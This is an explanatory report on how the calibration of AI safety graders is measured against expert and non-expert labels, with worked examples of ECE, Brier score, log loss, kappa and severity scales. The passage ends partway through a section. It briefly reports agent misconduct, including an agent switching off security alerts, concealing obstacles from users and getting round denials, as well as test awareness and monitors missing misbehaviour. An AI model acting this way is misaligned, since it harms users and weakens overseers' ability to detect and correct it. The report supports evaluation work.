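# Calibration of AI graders on safety judgements, compared with experts and non-experts

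## What is an AI safety grader, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

An AI safety grader is an AI system that judges the safety of what another AI system has written or done. It takes an output, such as a chatbot's answer or the log of a software agent at work, and returns a verdict, a score or a probability. Developers use graders because they can review far more material than humans can. In the strict sense, a grader is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of the answers to which it assigns a 90 per cent chance of being harmful, nine in ten are harmful.

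A parent asks a chatbot whether melatonin, a hormone taken as a sleep aid, is safe for their 10-year-old. The chatbot answers that it is generally safe and recommends trying it for a few weeks, without suggesting that the parent talk to a doctor. A judge must decide whether this answer breaks a rule against giving regulated advice, and how sure they are of that decision. A crowd worker (someone who labels data online for a small fee per item) might think the answer is no worse than the advice on any pharmacy website, and pass it with 70 per cent confidence. A paediatrician might fail it at once, because a child who cannot sleep may have a condition that a doctor should look at.

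Those two people are imaginary, but Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave the same case to a real grader in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. The grader was Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. It flagged a violation when its prompt contained only the rule on regulated advice, but not when the prompt contained the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long set of rules for model behaviour that includes the same rule. Across the models they tested, the inconsistency grew with the size of the ruleset and was almost always towards leniency. So calibration should be tested for a model together with its prompt and its rubric (the written instructions and scale by which it scores), rather than for the model alone.

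The paediatrician is an expert here, meaning a person with professional training in the matter judged, and the crowd worker is a non-expert. These labels depend on the subject, so the same paediatrician is a non-expert on whether a paragraph of virology would help someone build a weapon. Developers have long divided the work this way. In October 2023, for example, Anthropic described using crowd workers to measure how helpful or harmful its models were, and domain experts to attack the models in search of threats to national security. Studies differ in whom they count as an expert. In Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), which tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, the experts were experienced researchers in that field. A non-expert baseline is the performance of people without the relevant training on the same items and with the same rubric. Comparing an AI grader with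 this baseline shows whether it improves on the crowd workers it might replace, which is a lower bar than matching experts.

### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's engineers define a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance", which includes even a ten-line script that checks whether a file still exists. This report covers graders that are AI systems, which come in a few overlapping forms.

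A judge model is a general-purpose language model given a prompt with the rule, the output and a request for a verdict. Claude Haiku 5.5 served as a judge model in the melatonin case. Changing what a judge model looks for requires only a new prompt, which is convenient but, as that case shows, can also cause trouble. A guard model has a narrower job. Its developers train it to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often so that it can screen messages between a chatbot and its users and block any it flags.

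Rubric-based scorers give a score on a scale instead of a yes or no. Anthropic used one for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity first reviews a transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for some internal state, such as treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale. A 1 means the state is absent, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or above means the state connects to a concrete choice or action. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or above.

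The AI system can also assist a human grader, who decides after seeing the AI's critique, evidence or score. In this AI-assisted grading, the verdict and confidence are the person's, but the AI may have influenced both, so a test has to measure the person and the AI together.

### What the graders judge

Many graders judge how harmful a single response is, as with the melatonin answer. People often disagree about such cases. The usual practice of taking a majority vote among three to five raters discards that disagreement, a problem described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

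An agent acts through software tools as well as writing text, so the judge has to assess its actions too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several kinds of misconduct that the company tests for, including getting round explicit denials, concealing obstacles from users, exposing sensitive data and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, an agent switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. Few people would call that harmless, but it is harder to decide whether it rates a 4 or an 8 out of 10, because the agent seems to have clumsily misread an instruction, yet switching off security alerts would help an intruder.

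Fewer people have the knowledge to judge technical help that could serve a weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams produced biology reports with the help of Mythos 5.2. The highest-rated report came from a team of experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Both the scores and the time estimates could be badly off, and checking the 15-day estimate would require doing the work without the model.

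A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without support or a route to human help. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers seeking grants, therefore treats overrefusal as a failure alongside harmful compliance. A grader for these conversations needs criteria for what a good answer contains, not just a list of forbidden content.

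Some graders estimate the probability of a future event, for instance that users will find a way round a new model's safeguards within a month of its release. Testers can later check these estimates against what happened. The melatonin case has no such event, so people have to supply the reference label (the verdict that testers treat as correct).

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

A grader has probability calibration, the strict sense given at the start, if a share p of the items to which it gives probability p turn out to be true. This differs from accuracy. Suppose a judge model grades 100 chatbot answers, matches the reference label on 90, and gives every verdict 99 per cent confidence. Its 90 per cent accuracy is respectable, but a calibrated grader with that confidence would make about one mistake in 100 verdicts, not ten. If a team sends a human reviewer only the verdicts with confidence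 below 95 per cent, it will send none, and all ten mistakes will stand.

A well-calibrated grader also needs discrimination, the ability to separate or rank worse and better items, whatever numbers it gives them. If one answer in ten is harmful, a grader that gives every answer a 10 per cent chance of being harmful has perfect probability calibration. But it is useless for finding the harmful ones, because it gives the melatonin answer the same number as a soup recipe.

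A grader that rates on a scale has score calibration if its scores match the reference scores, both on average and at every level of the scale. In the invented example below, an expert panel and an AI grader rate the severity of five agent actions from 1 to 10.

| Agent's action | Expert panel | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted a test server without asking | 4 | 1 |
| Deleted a colleague's draft | 6 | 3 |
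| Used another employee's password to finish a task | 7 | 4 |
| Switched off security alerts | 8 | 5 |
| Erased customer records and hid the fact | 10 | 7 |

The grader puts the five actions in exactly the experts' order, so its discrimination is perfect, but each score is three points too low. A company that investigates every action scoring 6 or more would investigate four of the five using the experts' scores, but only one using the grader's.

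Here the error is the same all the way up the scale, which makes it easy to spot. Errors in opposite directions are harder to spot because they can cancel out in an average. If experts score two actions 2 and 10, and a grader scores them 5 and 7, the mean is 6 in both cases even though the grader is wrong about both actions.

"Calibrate" also has an everyday meaning, which is to adjust something until its results look right. The researchers in The Decoder's article calibrated a simulator of human raters against five real datasets in this sense. Anthropic uses the word in much the same way when it advises evaluation builders to "calibrate graders against human expert labels and report the agreement". In practice, somebody runs the grader on items that experts have already labelled, looks at the mismatches, rewrites the prompt or the rubric, and tries again. This is sensible work, but the resulting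 number is an agreement rate. The overconfident judge model above would score 90 per cent agreement, and the report would not show its overconfidence. The 60 per cent that Baig and colleagues give for one model's match with experienced researchers is also an agreement rate, and it doesn't show how sure the model was when it was wrong.

### Cut-offs and decisions

These distinctions would matter less if people only read the scores. Usually, though, a score crosses a line and something happens.

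A grader's flag may trigger an alert. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, runs graders over its products' output to catch failures of student safety, tone, teaching value and format. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at one stage only 0.6 per cent of the flags were correct, and that the false alarms drew scarce analysts away from failures that required product changes. When real failures are rare, even a small error rate on harmless messages can make most flags wrong. Changes including softer rubrics and a requirement that repeated runs all agree raised the share of correct flags to 49 per cent, and the graders still caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures.

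OpenAI tracks flags for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended) while a model is learning from rewards, and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the training run. It acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. Evaluations also inform release decisions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a developer decides whether to release a model.

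Which property a grader needs depends on the decision. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. For that comparison, discrimination may be enough. If the grader scores both models three points too low, the safer one still scores better. With a fixed cut-off, such an error can change the result. According to cheema, 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. If the judge scored transcripts near that cut-off one point too low, both shares should be higher, but readers couldn't tell by how much from the published percentages.

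Outsiders sometimes cannot tell where a threshold is. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have triggered it. Without that number, a reader cannot work out whether a one-point grading error would have changed the outcome.

### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's recommendations on safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026, cover how to design, run and report a test. The company starts from the view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It wants a safety evaluation to measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and the severity of that harm, as distinct from the model's capabilities. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, lists the three steps that the company puts first: defining what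 to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from statistical noise.

Judge models need validation because they have known faults. According to Business Standard, Anthropic notes that they may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses or prefer models from their own developer. For example, a judge may pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning. These faults are harder to handle than the flat three-point error in the table because they vary with the item. A preference for length raises only some scores, so it can also change the ranking, and a preference for the developer's own models undermines comparisons between developers. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic suggests scoring with a different model from the ones under test, reading a sample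 of transcripts by hand, and not having a model grade itself or related models.

Business Standard reports that Anthropic would involve psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk, well before the final check, to identify realistic situations and decide what counts as harmful and what an appropriate response looks like. The company also grades whole conversations and fails a model that responds inappropriately at any point, so a grader that judges four turns correctly but misjudges the fifth can return the wrong verdict. For wellbeing tests, Anthropic wants clinical and subject-matter experts involved particularly in cases on the border between pass and fail, where a grader should be less confident.

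In the same guidance, Anthropic doesn't ask for that confidence. It suggests breaking a complicated judgement into several dimensions and scoring each as a pass or a fail, which makes agreement with experts easy to count. Because a pass or fail score doesn't include a probability, such a test can show how often the grader agrees with the experts, but not whether it is overconfident.

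## How is a grader's calibration measured?

To test whether a grader's probabilities are calibrated, a tester needs the grader's probability and the reference label for each item. If the grader only outputs pass or fail, the tester must first obtain a probability from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the same model can be well calibrated under one method of reading its confidence and badly calibrated under another.

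### Getting a probability from a grader

The simplest method is to ask the judge model, in the prompt, for the probability that the response is harmful. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it on 15 models in *Confidence Bench*, asking each for an answer to a four-choice question and a probability from 0 to 100. When a model refused or wrote something unreadable, they recorded a random answer with 25 per cent confidence, because dropping those cases would have inflated the scores of models that refuse most on hard questions. Anyone testing a safety grader needs a similar rule, since a model may refuse to discuss the harmful text it is supposed to grade.

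A model's stated confidence may carry little information about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models of about that size a mixture of correct and plausible wrong answers to rate, and the models' stated confidence barely distinguished the two. Larger models can do better. In ffrench-Constant's test, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range from low to high, and it was right more often when its stated probability was higher.

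A tester with more access can skip the question and read the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At the point where the verdict goes, some of that probability falls on "safe" and some on "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turned these into a probability of harm for guard models by dividing one by the sum of both:

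P(unsafe) = q(unsafe) / (q(unsafe) + q(safe))

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to the token. If a guard model assigns 0.60 to "unsafe", 0.20 to "safe" and 0.20 to all other tokens, P(unsafe) is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The verdict would be "unsafe" at either 0.75 or 0.51, so the probability provides much information that the verdict omits. The division discards the 0.20 assigned to other tokens, which might have begun a refusal or a qualification. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines a practical limit, which is that one commercial service shows only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely verdict can be missing from the list.

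Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before them. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. The models' average token confidence in the same answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence looked better calibrated. These were short answers to quiz questions, so the effect on a one-word safety verdict may be smaller. Still, it would be unwise to measure a grader's token probabilities under a different prompt from the one it will use.

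Calibration is also harder to measure when a judge model reasons before its verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely judge models spread their probability over scores from 1 to 9. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. They suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty before it reaches the score. If so, token probabilities that follow a long chain of reasoning mostly show how firmly the reasoning led to the verdict, rather than how likely the verdict is to be right.

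The remaining method is to run the grader several times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it returns each verdict. If seven runs out of ten return "harmful", the probability is 0.7. This needs no special access, but ten runs take ten times as much computation as one and can only produce multiples of 0.1. The method also misses any mistake that the grader makes consistently. A judge model that never applies the rule on regulated advice will pass the melatonin answer in all ten runs.

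None of these methods is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 difficult science questions. The share of votes had the highest rank correlation with being right, at 0.31, against 0.21 for the stated number and 0.19 for a token-based measure, but with only 50 questions those differences could easily be chance. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) applied all the methods to the same judges. GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.39 with stated numbers, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with ten votes, but for Mistral-Nemo, stated numbers gave the largest gap. Anyone reporting a calibration figure therefore needs to say how they obtained the confidence.

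### The reliability diagram and ECE

Suppose a grader assigns a probability of harm to each of 200 chatbot responses, and a panel labels each response as harmful or harmless. To keep the arithmetic short, this grader uses only three probabilities.

| Probability given | Responses | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 21 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |

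A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. The points for a perfectly calibrated grader lie on the diagonal, where the share of harmful responses equals the probability the grader gave. All three points here lie below the diagonal, so the grader overstates the risk at each probability, and most at the highest.

Some of that could be luck. Even if a grader is perfectly calibrated, 40 responses it rates at 0.9 won't always include exactly 36 harmful ones. With 28 harmful out of 40, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 55 to 82 per cent. That excludes 90, so the overstatement at 0.9 is probably real. With 5 out of 100, the interval runs from about 2 to 11 per cent, which includes 10, so the grader's lowest probability may be well calibrated.

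Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For each group, take the gap between the probability given and the share harmful, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share harmful − probability given|

where n is the number of responses in the group and N the number in all. For the 200 responses this is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.11.

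The ECE is an average, so it can hide a large error in the group that matters. If a company blocks every response to which the grader gives a probability of 0.9, it should expect 4 of the 40 blocked responses to be harmless, but 12 are. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, is 0.20 and describes that company's problem better than the ECE of 0.11. The sign of the error is also useful. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report the average probability minus the observed rate, which for this grader is 0.38 − 0.27 = +0.11. This equals the ECE because the grader's probability is too high in all three groups.

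When errors point in different directions, ECE depends on how the tester groups the items. Many studies group them by the grader's confidence in its verdict instead of its probability of harm. A 0.1 probability of harm then becomes a verdict of "harmless" with confidence 0.9, and it goes into the same group as the verdicts of "harmful" with confidence 0.9. For the 200 responses, this group contains 140 verdicts, of which 95 + 28 = 123, or 88 per cent, are correct. The gap is now only 0.02, because the grader is underconfident in its "harmless" verdicts and overconfident in its "harmful" ones, and the errors nearly cancel. The gap for the 60 responses at 0.5 is still 0.15. The ECE comes to 0.06, just over half its earlier value, although the grader's judgements are the same.

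Real graders give many different probabilities, so testers have to sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and the choice of bins can have the same effect. Some researchers use the data to choose the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a grader can still have a low ECE without being able to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Of the 200 responses, 54 are harmful, a base rate of 0.27. A grader that gave all 200 a probability of 0.27 would be as useless as the one that couldn't tell the melatonin answer from a soup recipe, yet its ECE would be zero, better than that of the grader in the table. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the same warning about classifiers in general.

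### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score doesn't have this weakness, and it needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability given, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

A harmful response rated 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81, and a harmless one has a squared error of 0.01. The errors for the 100 responses rated 0.1 therefore add up to 5 × 0.81 + 95 × 0.01 = 5. The 60 rated 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 15, and the 40 rated 0.9 add 10. Dividing the total of 30 by 200 responses gives a Brier score of 0.150. The grader that always gives 0.27 scores 0.197, which is worse.

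To see where the 0.150 comes from, a tester can split it into parts, using a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Siegert (2013) sets it out in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability given and the share of harmful responses in each group. Despite the name, a lower value is better. For the 200 responses it is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.016. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share of harmful responses and the overall base rate, so it is large when the grader sorts responses into groups whose shares differ widely. Here it is 0.5 × 0.22² + 0.3 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.43² = 0.063. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and is here 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty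 is 0.016 − 0.063 + 0.197 = 0.150.

Reliability is therefore the calibration part of the Brier score, and resolution measures discrimination. The constant grader has perfect reliability and no resolution, so its Brier score is the full 0.197. Siegert calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because only then does it score better than the constant. In his artificial example, a forecaster fails this test through one kind of error. The true probability of an event is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, and the forecaster gives it exactly, except that he says 1 when it is 0.55. His reliability term is 0.034 and his resolution is 0.029, so he would have scored better by always saying 0.3. A grader that gives sensible probabilities for most responses, but assigns a probability of 1 to any that look somewhat suspicious, could fail in the same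 way.

The Brier score is also proper, which means that a grader can't improve its expected score by giving a probability other than its best estimate. The algebra is short. If the best estimate is p and the grader gives q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term is zero only when q equals p. For a response with a 0.35 chance of being harmful, giving 0.35 costs 0.2275 on average and giving 0.5 costs 0.25.

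Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a developer scored graders by the distance between probability and outcome, without squaring it. When the true probability is 0.35, a grader that reported 0.35 would get an average penalty of 0.455, while one that reported 0 would get 0.35. A developer who chose prompts by this score would end up with a grader that rounded its probabilities to 0 or 1, and would record the change as an improvement.

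Log loss is another proper score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the grader gave to the actual outcome, averaged over responses. The grader in the example scores 0.468, compared with 0.583 for a constant forecast of 0.27. Bröcker (2008) shows in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that strictly proper scores in general split into reliability and resolution, so log loss allows the same diagnosis as the Brier score.

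Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the grader gave its top 40 responses 0.99 instead of 0.9, its Brier score would rise only from 0.150 to 0.159, but its log loss would rise from 0.468 to 0.593, which is worse than the constant grader's. A grader that gives 0 to a response that proves harmful has an infinite log loss, however well it did on the rest. This severity may be right for a grader that clears responses with nobody checking, but it also means a few items can determine the result. Testers usually cap the probabilities just short of 0 and 1, and the choice of cap then affects the score.

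None of these scores measures only how well a grader knows its own limits. If two graders attach confidence 0.95 to every verdict, and one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.25 and their Brier scores 0.093 and 0.273, although neither grader's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this pattern in real models: pairs that differed more in accuracy also tended to differ more in ECE. When they compared two models only on questions that both had got right or both had got wrong, the model that was better calibrated on the full set was often the worse calibrated of the two.

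Which grader is better depends on what it will be used for. Someone who has to act on a verdict with 95 per cent confidence should prefer the grader with the ECE of 0.05, because its stated confidence is closer to its actual accuracy. But the ECEs are almost no help in judging how well either grader can pick out its own doubtful cases for human review.

### Why accuracy and kappa are not enough

Developers mostly publish accuracy scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families and found scores on dozens of capability and safety tests, but no calibration figures.

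Computing accuracy for the 200 responses requires turning probabilities into verdicts. Suppose the grader flags every response to which it gives a probability above 0.5. It then flags the 40 responses at 0.9, 28 of them correctly, and passes the other 160, 134 of them correctly. That is 162 correct out of 200, or 81 per cent.

Cohen's kappa adjusts the observed agreement of 0.81 for agreement expected by chance. The grader flags 20 per cent of responses and the panel calls 27 per cent harmful, so if their judgements were independent, they would agree on 0.20 × 0.27 + 0.80 × 0.73 = 0.638 of responses. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.81 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638) = 0.48.

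Both figures use only the verdicts. The table below shows the grader from the example, two others that flag the same 40 responses, and the constant grader.

| Probabilities given to the three groups | Accuracy | Kappa | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 81% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| 0.05, 0.35, 0.70 | 81% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.416 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 81% | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.190 | infinite |
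| 0.27 for every response | 73% | 0 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.583 |

The grader that gives 0.05, 0.35 and 0.70 is perfectly calibrated on these responses, while the one that gives only 0 and 1 is wrong about 38 of them, each time with a probability of 0 or 1. Both have the same accuracy and kappa. Graders in practice can also classify well but be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested a guard model called WildGuard on prompts written to get round safety rules. Its F1 score (which combines the share of harmful prompts it caught with the share of its flags that were right) was 92.8 per cent, but its ECE was 0.35.

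Measures of discrimination don't detect miscalibration either. The usual one, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It is 0.83 for both the original grader and the perfectly calibrated one, because they rank the groups in the same order.

Accuracy can also mislead when harm is rare, as it is in most ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a grader that passes everything is 99 per cent accurate, while one that catches 80 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 198 harmless ones is 97.8 per cent accurate. Kappa correctly ranks the second grader higher, at 0.41 compared with 0 for the first, which is a good reason to report it.

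Brier scores also look better when harm is rare. A grader that always gives 0.01 to those 10,000 responses gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks much better than the 0.150 in the earlier example but only equals the uncertainty term. Readers therefore need to know the base rate to interpret a Brier score.

### Severity scores and the choice of scale

Calibration for a grader that scores severity from 1 to 10 means how close its scores are to the experts'. Normalised mean absolute error (nMAE) is the average absolute difference between the grader's and experts' scores, divided by the range of the scale. Signed bias is the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score. Rank correlation measures only how closely the two agree on the order of the items, with 1 meaning the same order.

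The grader that scored five agent actions three points below the expert panel has an nMAE of 3 / 9 = 0.33, a signed bias of −3 and a rank correlation of 1. The grader that gave 5 and 7 to actions the experts scored 2 and 10 has the same nMAE and rank correlation, but its signed bias is 0. A developer could correct the first grader by adding three points to each score, but adding points would not help the second, whose scores cluster towards the middle of the scale. Detecting this clustering requires a plot of the grader's average score at each level of the expert scale, the counterpart of a reliability diagram.

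The result also depends on how the tester gets a single score from a judge model's probabilities. Suppose a judge puts 51 per cent of its probability on a severity of 3 and 49 per cent on 8. Its most likely score is 3 and its average is 5.5. If the 49 per cent were on 2 instead, the most likely score would still be 3, but the average would be 2.5. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for using the average because the most likely score discards this difference. Wang and colleagues found that the average matched human preferences more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons.

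The length of the scale can change how well models and people agree. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026). Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items came in equal numbers from six existing test sets, including ToxiGen, which concerns hate speech. The students used the scales in random order, with the items shuffled each time. Li and colleagues then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

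They measured agreement with nMAE and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Their version of ICC divides the variation between items by the sum of that variation and all the disagreement between raters, including any constant offset. For the five agent actions, the variation between actions is 10 and the three-point offset adds 9, so the ICC is 10 / 19 = 0.53, although the rank correlation is perfect.

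| Scale | ICC, all items | nMAE, all items | ICC, ToxiGen | nMAE, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.862 | 0.130 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.832 | 0.147 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.834 | 0.152 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement overall, but the advantage is small and doesn't hold for every dataset. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for a set of sentence pairs scored for similarity, and on 0–10 for a set of chatbot conversations. Each set contributed only 25 items, so a difference of 0.03 on ToxiGen is weak evidence by itself. The dip on 0–10 may also be partly due to the human raters. The six men agreed with one another noticeably less on that scale (an ICC of 0.836, against 0.904 on 0–5), while agreement among the six women hardly changed. All the raters were graduate students, so the study can't show which scale would bring a model's scores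 closest to those of toxicologists or security engineers.

The study gives better support for reporting ICC and nMAE together. On the 0–5 scale, the sentence pairs and a set of news summaries had almost the same nMAE, 0.102 and 0.100, but their ICCs were 0.905 and 0.582. When most items deserve similar scores, a grader can stay close to the human average without distinguishing better items from worse ones. A severity grader tested mainly on trivial mistakes could likewise have a low nMAE yet misjudge the few serious ones.

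Li and colleagues also compared each model with itself across the three scales, after converting all the scores to run from 0 to 1. The models were nearly consistent on ToxiGen, with an average ICC of 0.95, but less so on the chatbot conversations, where the average was 0.74. So a company that investigates every agent action scoring 6 out of 10 can't assume that a score of 3 out of 5 will pick out the same actions. It would have to run the grader again on the new scale and have its experts score the actions on that scale too.

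## Which people and which reference labels should an AI grader be compared with?

All these measures treat the reference label as correct. Suppose a paediatrician fails the melatonin answer and a crowd worker passes it. A grader that gives the answer a 90 per cent chance of breaking the rule has a squared error of 0.01 against the paediatrician's label and 0.81 against the crowd worker's. So before testing a grader, the tester has to decide whose judgement to use as the reference label.

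### Where reference labels come from

For questions that take training to answer, testers usually want a consensus of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI produces one for news reporting. Senior experts explain their reasoning in interviews, the company turns it into written standards, and a largely separate group of experts applies them to AI responses. When these experts disagree about a response, a senior expert settles the label. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company revises it. If no rewording would resolve the disagreement, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

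Experts who independently applied the finished standards reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the task. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, but it also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. These figures come from the company's evaluation of its own product. The company had already revised the standards to reduce disagreement, so experts using an untested rubric would probably agree less.

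Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong. A column by Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times describes a chatbot answer that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. Five reviewers whose rubric covered only the eligibility rules could all pass that answer. Shared mistakes are harder to correct where experts rarely learn how their judgements turned out. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. A paediatrician often finds out whether a child got better, but a virologist who judges whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon will almost never find out if that judgement was correct. Agreement among virologists on that question is therefore weaker evidence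 that they are right.

A majority vote is easier to organise because nobody has to settle the disputes, but it gives the same label to a 7–3 split as to a unanimous panel. Using the majority label instead of all the experts' labels can change which grader scores better. Suppose seven of ten experts call a response harmful, and one grader gives it a 0.7 probability of being harmful while another gives it 0.99. Against the majority label, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.0001. Averaged over all ten experts' labels, the errors are 0.21 and 0.29, and the grader that gave 0.7 does better. Scoring against all the labels therefore rewards a grader for estimating what share of experts would call the response harmful. This is a different quantity from the probability that the response is harmful, so the prompt should specify which one the grader is to estimate.

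Measuring the whole distribution also takes more raters. If 70 per cent of experts would call a response harmful, a panel of three will be unanimous 37 per cent of the time, and its labels will then show no disagreement.

Testers can avoid relying on opinion by planting faults. They might take the log of a well-behaved agent and insert a step in which it erases customer records, so that they know the right verdict in advance. But planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, so the fact that MagicSchool's graders caught every synthetic failure doesn't show how many real ones they missed. Also, if an untouched log contains a real fault that nobody noticed, a grader that finds it will be marked wrong.

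Later outcomes are the best labels for forecasts, but they arrive slowly, and the forecast can change them. If a developer delays a release because its grader gave a high probability of trouble, nobody will find out whether the grader was right.

The cheapest labels come from another model, as in some work by the safety organisation Apollo Research, but they make the test circular. If the grader and the labelling model both miss harmful information that comes with a warning, they will agree on those answers and the test will count the grader as correct. Goldfarb and colleagues found that a frontier model without their experts' standards agreed much less with the expert consensus on every measure of source quality, and that repeated changes to its prompt didn't close the gap. Labels from a model can show that a cheap grader reproduces an expensive one, but a tester needs expert labels to show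 that either matches experts.

### How disagreement limits the score

Suppose each of several experts gives the correct verdict on 80 per cent of responses, and their mistakes are independent. A grader that was always right would match any one expert's labels only 80 per cent of the time. It would match the majority vote of three experts about 90 per cent of the time, because the majority is wrong on the rest. A developer who reported 80 per cent agreement with one expert might think the grader needed work, although it couldn't be improved. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, make this objection to accuracy scores in general. They point out that individual people also disagree with the majority label, and readers can't tell whether a score is good without knowing how often this happens.

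Scores on a scale have a similar ceiling. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's ratings:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

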